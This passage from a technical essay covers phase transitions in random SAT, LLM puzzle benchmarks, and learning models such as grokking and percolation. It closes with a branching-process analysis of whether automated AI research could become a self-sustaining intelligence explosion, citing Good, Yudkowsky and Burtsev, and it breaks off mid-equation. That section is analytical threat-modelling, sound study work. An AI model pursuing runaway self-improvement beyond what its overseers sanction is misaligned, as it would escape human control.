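The proofs are less complete. Friedgut's theorem shows that the threshold is sharp for every k, but allows its location to drift as n grows. *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k* (Ding, Sly and Sun, 2014) ruled out drift for all k above some constant and showed that the physicists' formula gives the correct location. Earlier work had proved that the threshold for 2-SAT is exactly 1. Neither result covers 3-SAT, so 4.267 remains a well-supported prediction rather than a theorem.

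### Where the search takes longest

A typical solver sets one variable, works out what that forces, and continues until it finds a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it backtracks by undoing a recent choice and trying the alternative. In *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor (1991) measured how much computation such searches took on several kinds of random problem. One problem was to find a Hamilton circuit, a closed route that visits every node of a network once. As the number of links increased, the share of networks with a circuit rose abruptly from almost 0 to almost 1. The searches took the most computation near the start of that rise.

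They found similar peaks for graph colouring and 3-SAT. Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, found that 3-SAT formulas went from easy to hard and back to easy as the ratio of clauses to variables rose, with difficulty peaking at a ratio of about 4.3. They conjectured that the hard formulas would be hard for any reasonable algorithm.

A formula with few clauses has so many solutions that most choices lead to one. When there are many clauses, contradictions appear after a few choices, and each one eliminates a large part of the search. Near the threshold, a solver may set most of the variables before it meets a contradiction. Cheeseman and colleagues found many widely different near-solutions there, and their colouring algorithm sometimes backtracked to the beginning. Hard problems also occur well away from the threshold, where search time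 still grew exponentially with size on one family of networks that always had a circuit.

Solutions may become hard to find before they disappear. Physicists predict that as α rises towards the threshold, the solutions first separate into clusters, and later a few large clusters contain most of them. Ding and colleagues call the derivation highly non-rigorous, although there is some rigorous evidence for clustering. An algorithm that changes a few variables at a time could get stuck among near-solutions between clusters.

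This might help explain the gap between where solutions exist and where algorithms can find them. For large k, solutions exist up to about 2^k·ln 2 clauses per variable. As of 2014, the best algorithm with a proven guarantee reached only the order of 2^k·(ln k)/k. For k = 10, the two values are about 710 and 236 if the constant in the second formula is 1. The gap concerns what mathematicians have proved about known algorithms, so a better algorithm might close it.

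### A sharp threshold in an easy problem

Random XORSAT replaces each clause with an equation such as x + y + z = 1, where 1 means true, 0 means false, and a sum counts as 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even. An assignment satisfies each random equation with probability one half, so a system of m equations in n variables has 2^(n−m) solutions on average. Therefore, almost no large system with m/n above 1 has a solution. Ding and colleagues note that XORSAT is one of the few problems for which mathematicians have proved an exact threshold.

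Yet XORSAT is easy to solve on either side of its threshold. Adding x + y + z = 1 to x + y + w = 0 cancels x and y and leaves z + w = 1. Gaussian elimination repeats such additions to remove one variable at a time, until it reaches a solution or the contradiction 0 = 1. With n variables, this takes roughly n³ steps at most. For a thousand variables that is a billion steps, which a computer can do in seconds. Trying every assignment would mean checking up to 2^1000 of them.

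2-SAT is another easy problem with a sharp threshold. Cook and Mitchell (1997) report that it can be solved in time proportional to the formula's length. 2-SAT contradicts a conjecture by Cheeseman and colleagues that quickly solvable problems have no transition, or have one only at a bounded size. They found no transition in their own 2-SAT experiments, perhaps because they simplified the formulas before searching.

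Difficulty can also peak without a solubility threshold. The travelling salesman problem is to find the cheapest route that visits every city and returns to the start. Such a route always exists, but Cheeseman and colleagues found a sharp rise in search effort as they varied the spread of travel costs.

*Determining computational complexity from characteristic 'phase transitions'* (1999) proposes the finer rule that the computation needed grows only polynomially with problem size when the transition is continuous, but exponentially when it is discontinuous. Even under this rule, sharpness alone does not indicate how much computation a problem needs. A solubility threshold is therefore not necessarily a difficulty threshold, and showing that it is one requires measuring how much computation a particular method uses on each side.

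### Language models near the 3-SAT threshold

In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested five models on about 5,000 formulas with at most ten variables. In one version, each clause became a diner's likes and dislikes, and the model had to choose a menu that satisfied everyone or report that none existed. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 did well at low and high ratios, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near the threshold. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was more accurate near the threshold than the others were on the easy formulas, though it still made mistakes.

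A model could show this dip without searching. A random menu satisfies ten clauses 26% of the time, but 43 clauses only 0.3%. With ten variables and 80 clauses, the expected number of solutions is about 0.02, so always answering that no menu exists would be right about 98% of the time. A model that guessed a menu on short formulas and answered "none" on long ones would therefore do worst in the middle. Hazra and colleagues suggest that some models use such a shortcut.

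The 2-SAT results fit this explanation. R1 was almost perfect throughout, but the other models' accuracy again dipped near the threshold, even though a suitable algorithm solves 2-SAT easily.

R1's behaviour on 3-SAT looks more like real search. It wrote more reasoning tokens on the harder formulas, and its accuracy did not depend on how many solutions a formula had. It also backtracked in its written reasoning, although it sometimes stopped early or overlooked a clause. But a formula with ten variables has only 1,024 possible assignments, and the transition from satisfiable to unsatisfiable formulas is broad at that size. The test therefore gives little information about how difficulty grows in larger formulas.

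### Logic puzzles of increasing size

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 puzzles in which clues determine, for example, who lives in each house and what they drink. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M possible arrangements, from 4 for the smallest puzzles to about 10¹⁷ for the largest. The table shows the percentage of puzzles each model solved completely.

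| Model | Under 10³ arrangements | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Lin and colleagues call the decline a "curse of complexity". The groups are too broad to show a threshold, and the reasoning models' scores fell gradually over many orders of magnitude. Part of the decline may also come from exact-match scoring, since larger puzzles have more cells to get right.

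A model that scores low with one attempt per puzzle can also score much higher with many. When Lin and colleagues drew 128 answers from GPT-4o for each puzzle and counted it as solved if any was correct, the score rose from 19.6% to 92.9% in the second group and from 2.5% to 49.0% in the third. If GPT-4o had a 2.5% chance per attempt on every puzzle in the third group, it would have solved about 96% of them within 128 attempts. The lower score suggests that it had a reasonable chance on some of these puzzles and almost none on others.

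### The Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported a more abrupt failure on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which N disks of different sizes start in a stack on one of three pegs. The player must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves. Each model had to list every move, and a single illegal move made the answer wrong. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, with up to 64,000 tokens of output for Claude and the DeepSeek models.

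Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking was almost perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves), but Shojaee and colleagues say its accuracy collapsed at eight or more (255 moves). DeepSeek R1 scored 18.2% at eight disks and collapsed at nine. The models also wrote less reasoning on puzzles larger than those at which their accuracy collapsed, and giving them the algorithm did not help. Accuracy collapsed similarly on three other puzzles, including one about ferrying actors and their agents across a river.

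*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that listing every move tests execution more than problem-solving. In preliminary tests, models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 wrote short programs that solved the puzzle for 15 disks, with very high accuracy. This suggests the models could produce the right method even where listing every move would have been impractical. However, the recursive program is a common textbook exercise, so they may have memorised it.

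Another objection is that the original test included puzzles with no solution, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out. The revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* restricts the river puzzle to fewer than six pairs. The main result for that puzzle still holds, because models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings.

The revision also drops Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, to address concerns about output limits. Those limits may still matter at 12 disks. If each move takes about ten tokens to write, a full list of moves takes about 41,000 tokens. The prompt required a full list in both the reasoning and the answer, which would bring the total to about 82,000. But at eight disks, two lists would take only about 5,000 tokens, so the limit cannot explain the failures there.

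These three sets of tests used models released by spring 2025. The sizes at which those models failed may not apply to later ones.

### Long solutions or a true limit

A constant error rate per move would also make accuracy fall steeply as disks are added, because every move must be right, just as every token must be in exact-match scoring. If errors are independent, a model that gets each move right with probability 99.9% solves an N-disk puzzle with probability 0.999^(2^N − 1). The table compares this with a higher constant error rate and with an error rate that doubles for each added disk.

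| Error rate per move | 5 disks | 7 disks | 8 disks | 10 disks | 12 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% at every size | 97% | 88% | 77% | 36% | 2% |
| 1% at every size | 73% | 28% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% at 5 disks, doubling with each disk | 97% | 60% | 13% | 0% | 0% |

For any small, constant error rate per move, the number of moves must grow about 22-fold for accuracy to fall from 90% to 10%. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so this fall happens over about 4.5 disks. Cutting the error rate to a tenth shifts the accuracy curve by about 3.3 disks without changing its shape.

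R1's results are consistent with a constant error rate per move. A score of 18.2% at eight disks implies a rate of about 0.7%, which predicts a score of 3% at nine disks. A model with a true accuracy of 3% would fail all 25 attempts a little under half the time.

Claude's results fit a constant error rate less well. If Claude solved at least 90% of five-disk puzzles, then at a constant rate it should solve at least 42% of eight-disk puzzles, but Shojaee and colleagues report a collapse there. Claude also made its first error before move 50 in the 12-disk puzzle. An error rate of about 2% per move would produce such early errors, but Claude would then solve only about 53% of five-disk puzzles. Its error rate therefore seems to have risen with the number of disks, though perhaps not steadily, since it got past move 100 with ten disks.

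In the last row of the table, accuracy falls from 90% to 10% within about two disks even though the error rate rises smoothly. A rising error rate therefore does not necessarily mean there is a threshold. A true limit would require the error rate to jump between one size and the next.

Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random errors by running R1 at temperature zero, where a model always chooses its most probable token. R1's accuracy still collapsed, at eight disks. But the puzzle has only one starting position for each number of disks, so a model at temperature zero gives essentially the same answer on every run. Its accuracy at each size must be close to 0% or 100%, which makes a sudden drop unavoidable if the model ever fails.

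The river puzzle is stronger evidence that length is not the only cause of failure. Claude's first error could come as early as the fourth of 11 crossings, whereas a model with a 0.1% chance of error per crossing would solve the whole puzzle 99% of the time. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* argues that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty, because each Tower of Hanoi move follows from a simple rule while shorter puzzles may require search. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of the river puzzle in training.

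An experimenter could separate the effect of length from that of size by keeping the number of moves fixed and varying the number of disks. In the shortest solution, the first 31 moves of any larger puzzle involve only the five smallest disks and are the same as the five-disk solution except for the names of the pegs. If accuracy on those 31 moves is the same with 5, 8 and 12 disks, length explains the collapse. If accuracy falls gradually as disks are added, the extra disks make each move harder. If it stays steady through seven disks and collapses at eight, that is evidence of a true limit.

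The experimenter could also start the model from correct positions partway through the solution and ask for the next ten moves. This would measure the error rate at each stage without the effect of earlier mistakes. If errors become more common only late in a long answer, the model may be losing track of the position, and asking it to restate the position every ten moves should delay the collapse.

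## Judging phase-transition models of neural networks

Tests on puzzles show where trained models fail, but not how a network gains an ability. Several theories describe that gain as a phase transition, in which training data, training time or model size plays the role that temperature does in a magnet.

Three standards help in judging a phase-transition model of a neural network. The model should name a measurable control parameter and a measurable order parameter. The transition should follow from a calculation rather than from fitting a curve, because a curve with enough adjustable constants will fit almost any sharp rise. Researchers should also have seen the transition outside the simplified system built to produce it.

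### A derived jump: the binary perceptron

A perceptron, the simplest neural network, multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes or no according to the sign of the sum. In a binary perceptron, every weight is +1 or −1. Suppose a "teacher" perceptron with hidden weights labels a set of random examples, and we pick a "student" at random from all the weight settings that reproduce those labels. The control parameter α is the number of examples per weight, and the order parameter is the student's error rate on new examples.

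When N is very large, the error falls gradually to about 26% as α rises to 1.245, then drops to zero. Géza Györgyi, and separately Haim Sompolinsky, Naftali Tishby and Sebastian Seung, worked this out in 1990.

The jump comes from a competition between entropy, here the logarithm of how many students there are with a given error, and the error itself. If k of the student's weights differ from the teacher's, the overlap between them is R = 1 − 2k/N and the student's error is

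ε = arccos(R)/π.

The number of such students is the number of ways to choose k weights out of N. Each fits all αN examples with probability (1 − ε)^(αN). The table shows the product of this number and this probability for 1,000 weights and 1,245 examples.

| Weights that differ | Error | Students of this kind | Expected number that fit every example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 10²³ | 10⁻¹² |
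| 50 | 14% | 10⁸⁵ | 15 |
| 150 | 25% | 10¹⁸² | 10²⁴ |
| 500 | 50% | 10²⁹⁹ | 10⁻⁷⁵ |

Students very close to the teacher almost never survive, because there are few of them and their error, which grows with the square root of k, is already considerable. The survivors are therefore the teacher itself and a large group of students with an error of around 25%. Further examples eliminate this group until only the teacher is left. The error then drops abruptly to zero because no surviving students had errors in between. If the weights can take any value, students can be arbitrarily close to the teacher, and the error falls smoothly, roughly in proportion to 1/α.

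The expected numbers in the table are higher than the typical number of remaining students because a few unusual training sets leave an enormous number of them. Expected numbers overstated the solutions of random 3-SAT for the same reason. Using the expected number of remaining students puts the transition at α = 1.45 instead of 1.245. The physicists calculated the typical number, using a method that was not rigorous at the time. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) say in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* that later work rigorously proved that such transitions exist.

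At the threshold of 1.245, the examples determine the answer, but a practical method may not find it. A search can stay stuck among students with a high error until α reaches about 1.49, much as supercooled water stays liquid below its freezing point.

This theory does very well on measurable parameters and derivation, but poorly on the remaining standard. It assumes binary weights, random inputs and a teacher with exactly the same form as the student. Language models train with weights that vary almost continuously, and the perceptron's jump disappears with such weights.

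### Grokking

Grokking, the delayed generalisation described earlier, started as an observation without a theory. Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 after training small transformers on tables of operations such as division modulo 97. When trained on half the table, the network answered the training questions almost perfectly within 1,000 steps but took nearly a million to do as well on the rest. Less data made the wait much longer. On one task, when the training share was around 25–30%, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median wait by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would make it five to eight times as long.

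Nanda and colleagues looked inside a network in 2023 to see what happened during such a wait. They trained a one-layer transformer to add a and b modulo 113 and worked out its method. The network had converted the numbers into sines and cosines at a few frequencies w, and combined them to score each possible answer c by a sum of terms

cos(w(a + b − c)).

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With only one frequency, a wrong answer can score almost as high. At w = 2π/113, for example, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. Using several frequencies together separates the right answer clearly from the wrong ones, because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency usually scores low at another.

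Because the researchers knew which general method the network was learning, they could measure its progress. They removed everything except the key frequencies from the network's output and found that the resulting accuracy improved long before ordinary test accuracy did. The network had memorised its examples by about 1,400 passes through the data, then gradually built the general method until about pass 9,400. Over the next 4,600 passes, weight decay removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with new questions, and test accuracy rose sharply.

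This is strong evidence that accuracy can rise suddenly after slow internal change. It is less useful for predicting such a rise, because Nanda and colleagues identified the key frequencies from a finished network, and someone watching a new ability form would not know what to measure.

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel derived a first-order transition for two-layer networks that learn either a cubic polynomial or modular addition. They treated a network after long, noisy training as a random draw from a probability distribution. On one side of the transition, the hidden neurons' weights follow a single bell curve. On the other, the weights of some neurons form new peaks aligned with the rule to be learned while the rest remain in the original peak, much as ice and water can coexist.

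This does not necessarily contradict the gradual progress that Nanda and colleagues found, because the control parameters differ. A threshold in the amount of data concerns the state training eventually settles into, while the progress measures follow one run on its way there. The measures do make one explanation of the delay unlikely. If the network had stayed in a memorising state until random noise happened to push it out, the measures should have stayed flat until then. Their steady improvement looks more like a slow drift under weight decay.

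The evidence also comes mostly from toy systems. In a survey of research into how neural networks work internally, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) place the modular arithmetic studies among work on toy models. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* says that studies of emergence usually concern networks that rarely see the same example twice. Explanations that begin with perfect memorisation of a fixed training set are therefore unlikely to apply to those networks.

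### Percolation on a graph of concepts

That paper has its own definition of emergence, with three conditions. Performance on a task must improve nonlinearly, several tasks must improve together, and the network must learn a structure in the data at the same moment. Learning the structure explains why the tasks improve together. For example, a network that has just learned grammar should get better at every task that requires well-formed sentences.

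To test the idea, the researchers invented a language with 900 entities, such as "man", and 18,000 properties, such as "tall". They divided both equally among ten classes. Each entity could appear with a random 15% of the properties in its class. A transformer learned to generate sentences, unscramble shuffled ones and write sentences containing given words.

The network learned in three stages. It learned grammar first, over about 100 training iterations. At about 1,000 iterations, it went from almost never to almost always combining subjects, objects and verbs that belong together. Its score for matching entities with descriptive properties plateaued at about 15% until around 10,000 iterations, then rose in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, reaching 30–35%. Performance on the other tasks improved shortly after each of these changes.

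The percolation model covers only the descriptive stage. Suppose the training data include a walking man, a stoic man and a walking lawyer, but no stoic lawyer. The network can still connect "lawyer" to "stoic" through a chain of links, from lawyer to walking to man to stoic. No such chain connects a telephone to walking. The order parameter is the share of pairs connected by some chain, and the control parameter is the density p of links.

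The threshold follows from a short count. Each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties. Starting from an entity, one reaches about 1,800p properties, each of which leads to about 90p further entities. The chain keeps growing if the product is above 1, so

p_c = 1/√(90 × 1,800) ≈ 0.0025.

That is about 400 links per class, or 4,000 in all. The model predicts a sudden change in slope rather than a jump, because a giant component grows continuously from zero, and the descriptive score did change slope. The delay from adding properties, described earlier, also fits the model. The model does not explain the abrupt gain at 1,000 iterations.

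The location of the threshold fits the model less well. Each iteration used a fresh batch of sentences, so the network had probably seen 4,000 different pairs long before iteration 10,000. Either a link forms only after many sightings, or something else held the network back.

The predicted scaling depends on how many sightings a link needs. Quadrupling the properties doubles the links required, as noted earlier, but it doubles the data needed only if one sighting per link is enough. If a link needs r sightings and most pairs have had fewer, the share of pairs with r sightings grows as the r-th power of the data per pair. The data needed then grows as K^(1 − 1/(2r)), where K is the number of properties, so quadrupling K multiplies the data by 2.8 if r is 2 and by 3.5 if r is 5. A delay alone therefore fits many versions of the model. An experimenter could distinguish them by measuring the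 exponent and counting sightings.

The main results are averages over three random starting points, which could make three abrupt changes at different times look like one gradual change. Still, this model goes further than most because it derives a threshold from a structure that the experimenter can vary, so experiments could show that it is wrong.

### A solvable model of attention

An attention layer, the main component of a transformer, sets how much each word in a text draws on the others. It can weight the other words by position, for example by always using the previous word, or by meaning. Cui and colleagues found a transition between these two methods in a model simple enough to solve.

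In this model, a teacher combines the words of a sentence using both position and meaning, and a single attention layer learns to reproduce the teacher's output from n sentences. A vector with d components represents each word. The control parameter is n/d, and the order parameters are the overlaps of the learned weights with the teacher's weights and with the vectors that encode position. As n and d grow together, these overlaps stop varying between training sets, and a closed set of equations gives their values.

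The training loss has two minima, one positional and one semantic. The positional minimum can be lower when there are few examples, but the semantic one is lower beyond a critical value of n/d, so the best solution switches. Both minima have the same loss at the switch, so a plot of the lowest training loss would show only a kink, even though the mechanism changes abruptly. The switch matters in practice because the attention layer outperforms a simple position-only linear model only after it has learned to use meaning.

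These equations describe the lowest minimum, but training may end in the other one. A network that starts near the positional solution could stay there well past the critical point. The model also assumes that the words of a sentence are independent random vectors and that the weight matrix is low-rank. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that, for real models, there is no tractable way to take the limit in which a sharp transition exists.

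### Two groups of outcomes across random seeds

A random seed fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. In most studies of scale, researchers train only one network per size, so they cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, only one of which could add the longer numbers.

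The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size. The average accuracy and the share of successful runs rose more gradually, apart from a large step between two layers and three. Plotting only one run per size can make a steady rise in the odds of success look like a jump. Suppose the probability of success at five sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and a run scores 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. With one run per size, 57% of plots will show zeros followed by a single jump to 100. The rest will look erratic or flat.

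The split appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers or two attention heads (the units that compare words) per layer. Zhao and colleagues take this as the minimum capacity for the task, well below the size at which most runs succeed. But because layers and heads come only in whole numbers, we cannot tell from the data whether the change is a jump or a steep rise.

The evidence from a real language model is narrower. Retraining such a model 80 times from scratch would take too much compute, so the researchers reset only the last attention layer and the output layer of the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-0.5B, then continued training it on news mixed with questions from MMLU. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mix, most runs scored near zero. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% all 80 runs scored roughly 25% or more. Random guessing also scores about 25% on a four-option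 test. The lower group had failed to answer in the required format, so the split mainly reflects whether the model learned the format, not how well it knew the subjects.

Two groups at the same input are what a first-order transition produces where both phases can exist. There are at least two other explanations.

- **Unfinished training.** Suppose every run will eventually succeed, after a random wait. If runs stop at 30,000 steps, as in the addition experiments, an average wait of 60,000 steps gives 39% successes. Cutting the average wait to 30,000 gives 63%, and cutting it to 15,000 gives 86%. The final scores form two groups, but a longer run would merge them.
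- **A lasting choice between two rules.** In another experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb, or move the main one. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70% on sentences that separate the rules. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored zero. Both rules fit the training examples, so chance can decide between them at any size.

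In the addition task, failures persisted even in the largest networks tested, which had 12 layers. A first-order transition in a large system would confine the mixed outcomes to a narrow range of inputs. An experimenter could test whether the failed runs needed more training by training them ten times as long. If they still fail, the experimenter could then vary a separate measure of system size and see whether the mixed range shrinks.

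### Claimed transitions in language models

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* describes a change in networks with 3.6 million parameters that learned to write Shakespeare one letter at a time. All five runs used the same network size and the same text. Between about 230 and 250 epochs, the average length of correct words began to climb from 1.5 letters to 2.5 and several statistics changed together, while the loss stayed smooth.

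The main statistic is the index of dispersion, D. The researchers cut the generated text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. Rare, independent events give D = 1. In the experiment, D for correct words started near 1 and fell below it, and D for incorrect words did the reverse. The researchers interpret this as a change from random to structured language.

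Gradual improvement would produce the same exchange. If each word is independently correct with probability q, the number of correct words in a 21-word window has a mean of 21q and a variance of 21q(1 − q), so D, the ratio of variance to mean, is 1 − q. For incorrect words, D = q.

| Share of words that are correct | D for correct words | D for incorrect words |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
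| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The two values swap whenever accuracy rises from low to high, even slowly. Another statistic, which measures how far the whole distribution of counts is from the one for rare events, also depends on q, so the agreement between the two statistics is much weaker evidence than it seems.

The brief return of D towards 1 during the change does not follow from this formula unless accuracy dipped. The paper also reports that the variety of incorrect words peaked at step 250, and compares this with a system crossing a barrier between two phases. A simpler explanation is that longer words can be wrong in more ways, because there are 26 strings of one letter but 17,576 of three. A network that has begun to write longer words but is not yet good at it will produce a greater variety of errors.

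The 2026 studies of grokking described earlier compare more network sizes, but they don't rule out smooth alternatives either. For example, the gradient bursts could grow with network size without any threshold.

Barez and colleagues describe calls for researchers to make falsifiable and reproducible claims about the inner workings of networks. Researchers who claim that a transition occurs could do this by predicting, before training begins, the step or size at which it should happen.

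The best evidence outside toy systems concerns induction heads, pairs of attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers in 2022. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, a measure of how much the models benefit from earlier text rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (units of log probability), which means that earlier text went from raising the probability of the correct token by a factor of less than 1.16 to raising it by a factor of about 1.5.

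This change has a measurable input, a continuous output and an identified mechanism, and it happened at a similar point in models of different sizes. But Olsson and colleagues observed the timing and did not derive it. The change was also spread over a doubling of the training data, so it could follow a steep but smooth curve.

### The objection from complexity science

Krakauer and colleagues doubt that the comparison with physical phase transitions holds at all. One objection is that temperature is a single number, while the "scale" of a language model covers billions of interdependent weights and a vast body of text. This seems too strong. A magnet also has more than one control parameter, and changing them together along a fixed path gives a single input. A developer who increases data and model parameters by a fixed recipe does the same. The objection does show that a threshold depends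 on the recipe, and that another mix of data and model parameters could put it elsewhere.

They also argue that behaviour alone cannot show that a network has entered a new phase. A computer program may do nothing useful until someone adds the last loop, and then work perfectly even though the rest of the program has not been reorganised. In a network trained on a huge body of human text, a jump in a test score might likewise mean only that the last of several parts is now in place.

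Krakauer and colleagues require emergence to provide a simpler description, which must therefore come from inside the network. They find internal evidence more convincing than test scores, and cite unpublished work on an image network whose weight statistics changed form just where the test error peaked. The modular addition network also meets this requirement fairly well, since a few frequencies replace thousands of memorised sums. The percolation study meets it partly, because its graph describes simply what the network learned, but the evidence that the network uses such a graph comes from the network's answers.

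### Predicting when a capability will appear

None of these theories predicts the model size or date at which a specific capability of a large language model will appear. To do so, each would need information that nobody has for a capability such as writing secure software.

| Theory | Input that sets the threshold | What a forecaster would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Binary perceptron | Examples per weight | The exact form of the rule to be learned |
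| Grokking | Share of all possible examples in the training set | The full set of possible examples |
| Percolation | Density of links between concepts | The relevant concepts, and how many sightings form a link |
| Attention model | Sentences per dimension | How far the task depends on position and on meaning |

The theories are more useful for predicting the direction of a change in small experiments, where the researcher controls the data, than for calculating exact values for a language model. For example, more properties should delay generalisation, and more examples should favour attention by meaning. But multiplying 1.245 by the number of weights in a language model would give a meaningless number.

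Results across seeds suggest a more direct method that needs no theory of the mechanism. Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting the probability that a run succeeds separately from the performance of a successful run. Suppose 10% of runs succeed at one size and 50% at ten times that size. A logistic curve in the logarithm of size then predicts 90% success after another tenfold increase. With 20 runs at each size, however, an approximate 95% interval for the size increase needed to go from 50% to 90% success is about 1 to 110 times. With 200 runs at each size, it is 5 to 21 times.

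Researchers can train a network hundreds of times if each run takes a few hours, but they can't do this with a large language model. A developer who trains only one large model also needs to know whether that run will succeed, and they can't predict that even if they know the probability of success is exactly 50%.

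## Estimating whether a feedback loop is above its critical point

The theories in the previous section treat each training run separately, but AI developers also use their models to help build the next ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how this could become a loop in which better AI enlarges the effective research workforce, which then produces still better AI. Whether the loop fades or sustains itself depends on how much further improvement each improvement causes.

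### The threshold at one

The simplest model of such a loop is a branching process, in which each event causes a random number of new events in the next generation. The average of that number is the reproduction number, m. One event leads on average to m events in the next generation, m² in the one after, and so on. If m is below one, the expected total, including the first event, is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m).

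This is 2 events at m = 0.5, 10 at m = 0.9 and 100 at m = 0.99, so the total can become large before m reaches one. When m is above one, a chain can continue without limit.

A chain can still die out by chance when m is above one. If the number of new events each event triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the probability S that a chain from a single event never ends satisfies S = 1 − exp(−mS). This is the giant-component equation with m in place of c. At m = 1.1, S is 18%, so 82% of chains die out. But if ten independent events each start a chain, all ten chains die out only 14% of the time.

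The table gives the average number of events in two later generations, starting from one event.

| m | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th generation | 0.35 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 100th generation | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 1 | 2.7 | 14,000 |

In the tenth generation, the average number of events rises gradually with m, with no abrupt change at m = 1. By the hundredth, the rise is very steep. More generations therefore sharpen the transition, as a larger system does in finite-size scaling. If each generation takes a time T, the average number of events grows at the rate ln(m)/T. This rate changes smoothly from negative to positive at m = 1, so the output need not jump there.

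### The first nuclear reactor

In a nuclear reactor, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, releasing more neutrons that can split other nuclei. Physicists call the reproduction number for this chain reaction k. Enrico Fermi's team brought the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, to a k of about 1.0006 on 2 December 1942. Its neutron count doubled only every minute or two, and the team shut it down at a power of about half a watt.

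At that k, the neutron count takes ln(2)/0.0006, or about 1,155, generations to double. Most neutrons emerge immediately and, in a graphite pile, cause the next fission within about a millisecond. If all neutrons did so, the count would double in 1.2 seconds. But about 0.65% of them come from fission fragments that decay about 13 seconds later on average. These delayed neutrons raise the average generation time to roughly 0.085 seconds and the doubling time to about a minute and a half.

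The speed changes drastically only above about k = 1.0065, where the immediate neutrons can sustain the reaction without the delayed ones. At k = 1.01, the count would double in about a fifth of a second.

Physicists can also locate the critical point while a pile is still subcritical. Such a pile multiplies the neutrons from a steady source by 1/(1 − k), so the reciprocal of the neutron count falls toward zero as k approaches one. Fermi's team used such measurements to predict how many layers of graphite and uranium they would need to reach criticality.

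### From neutrons to research

In the late 1940s, John von Neumann described a critical point for machines that build other machines. He thought that below a "critical size" each machine would produce simpler ones, but above it the process could "become explosive" (quoted in Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*).

I. J. Good applied similar reasoning to intelligence in 1965. He argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, later developed the idea as recursive self-improvement, which Zhang and colleagues describe as improvement in a system's capacity to improve. In 2008 he used Fermi's pile to argue that it matters greatly whether each self-improvement triggers, on average, slightly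 fewer or slightly more than one further improvement.

The comparison works well for the threshold and the role of delay, but less well for how difficulty changes over time. One generation of neutrons doesn't make the next much harder to produce, at least until the fuel heats up or runs down, whereas research ideas may get harder to find because each can be discovered only once. For example, developers have already removed much of the duplicated text from their training data and cannot get that gain again.

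Good's conclusion therefore does not follow from his premise. Each machine could design a better one, but the improvements could shrink until progress almost stops. A reproduction number for AI research has to compare how much each improvement helps further research with how much harder it makes that research.

### Gain divided by difficulty

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes that comparison with the ratio

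R = (realised gain)/(hardening of the frontier).

The realised gain is how much a small improvement in AI raises later research productivity, counting only the benefit that survives testing, integration and training of the next model. Hardening is how much the same improvement lowers productivity by using up easier ideas. R is the realised gain divided by hardening. If an improvement could raise later productivity by 10% but only 60% of that benefit survives, the realised gain is 6%. If the improvement also makes further progress 5% harder, R is 6/5, or 1.2.

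To find the threshold, let u be a small lead over the path that AI progress would otherwise follow. If v is the speed of progress, g the realised gain, s the hardening and τ the delay before an improvement helps research, then

du/dt = −vs·u(t) + vg·u(t − τ).

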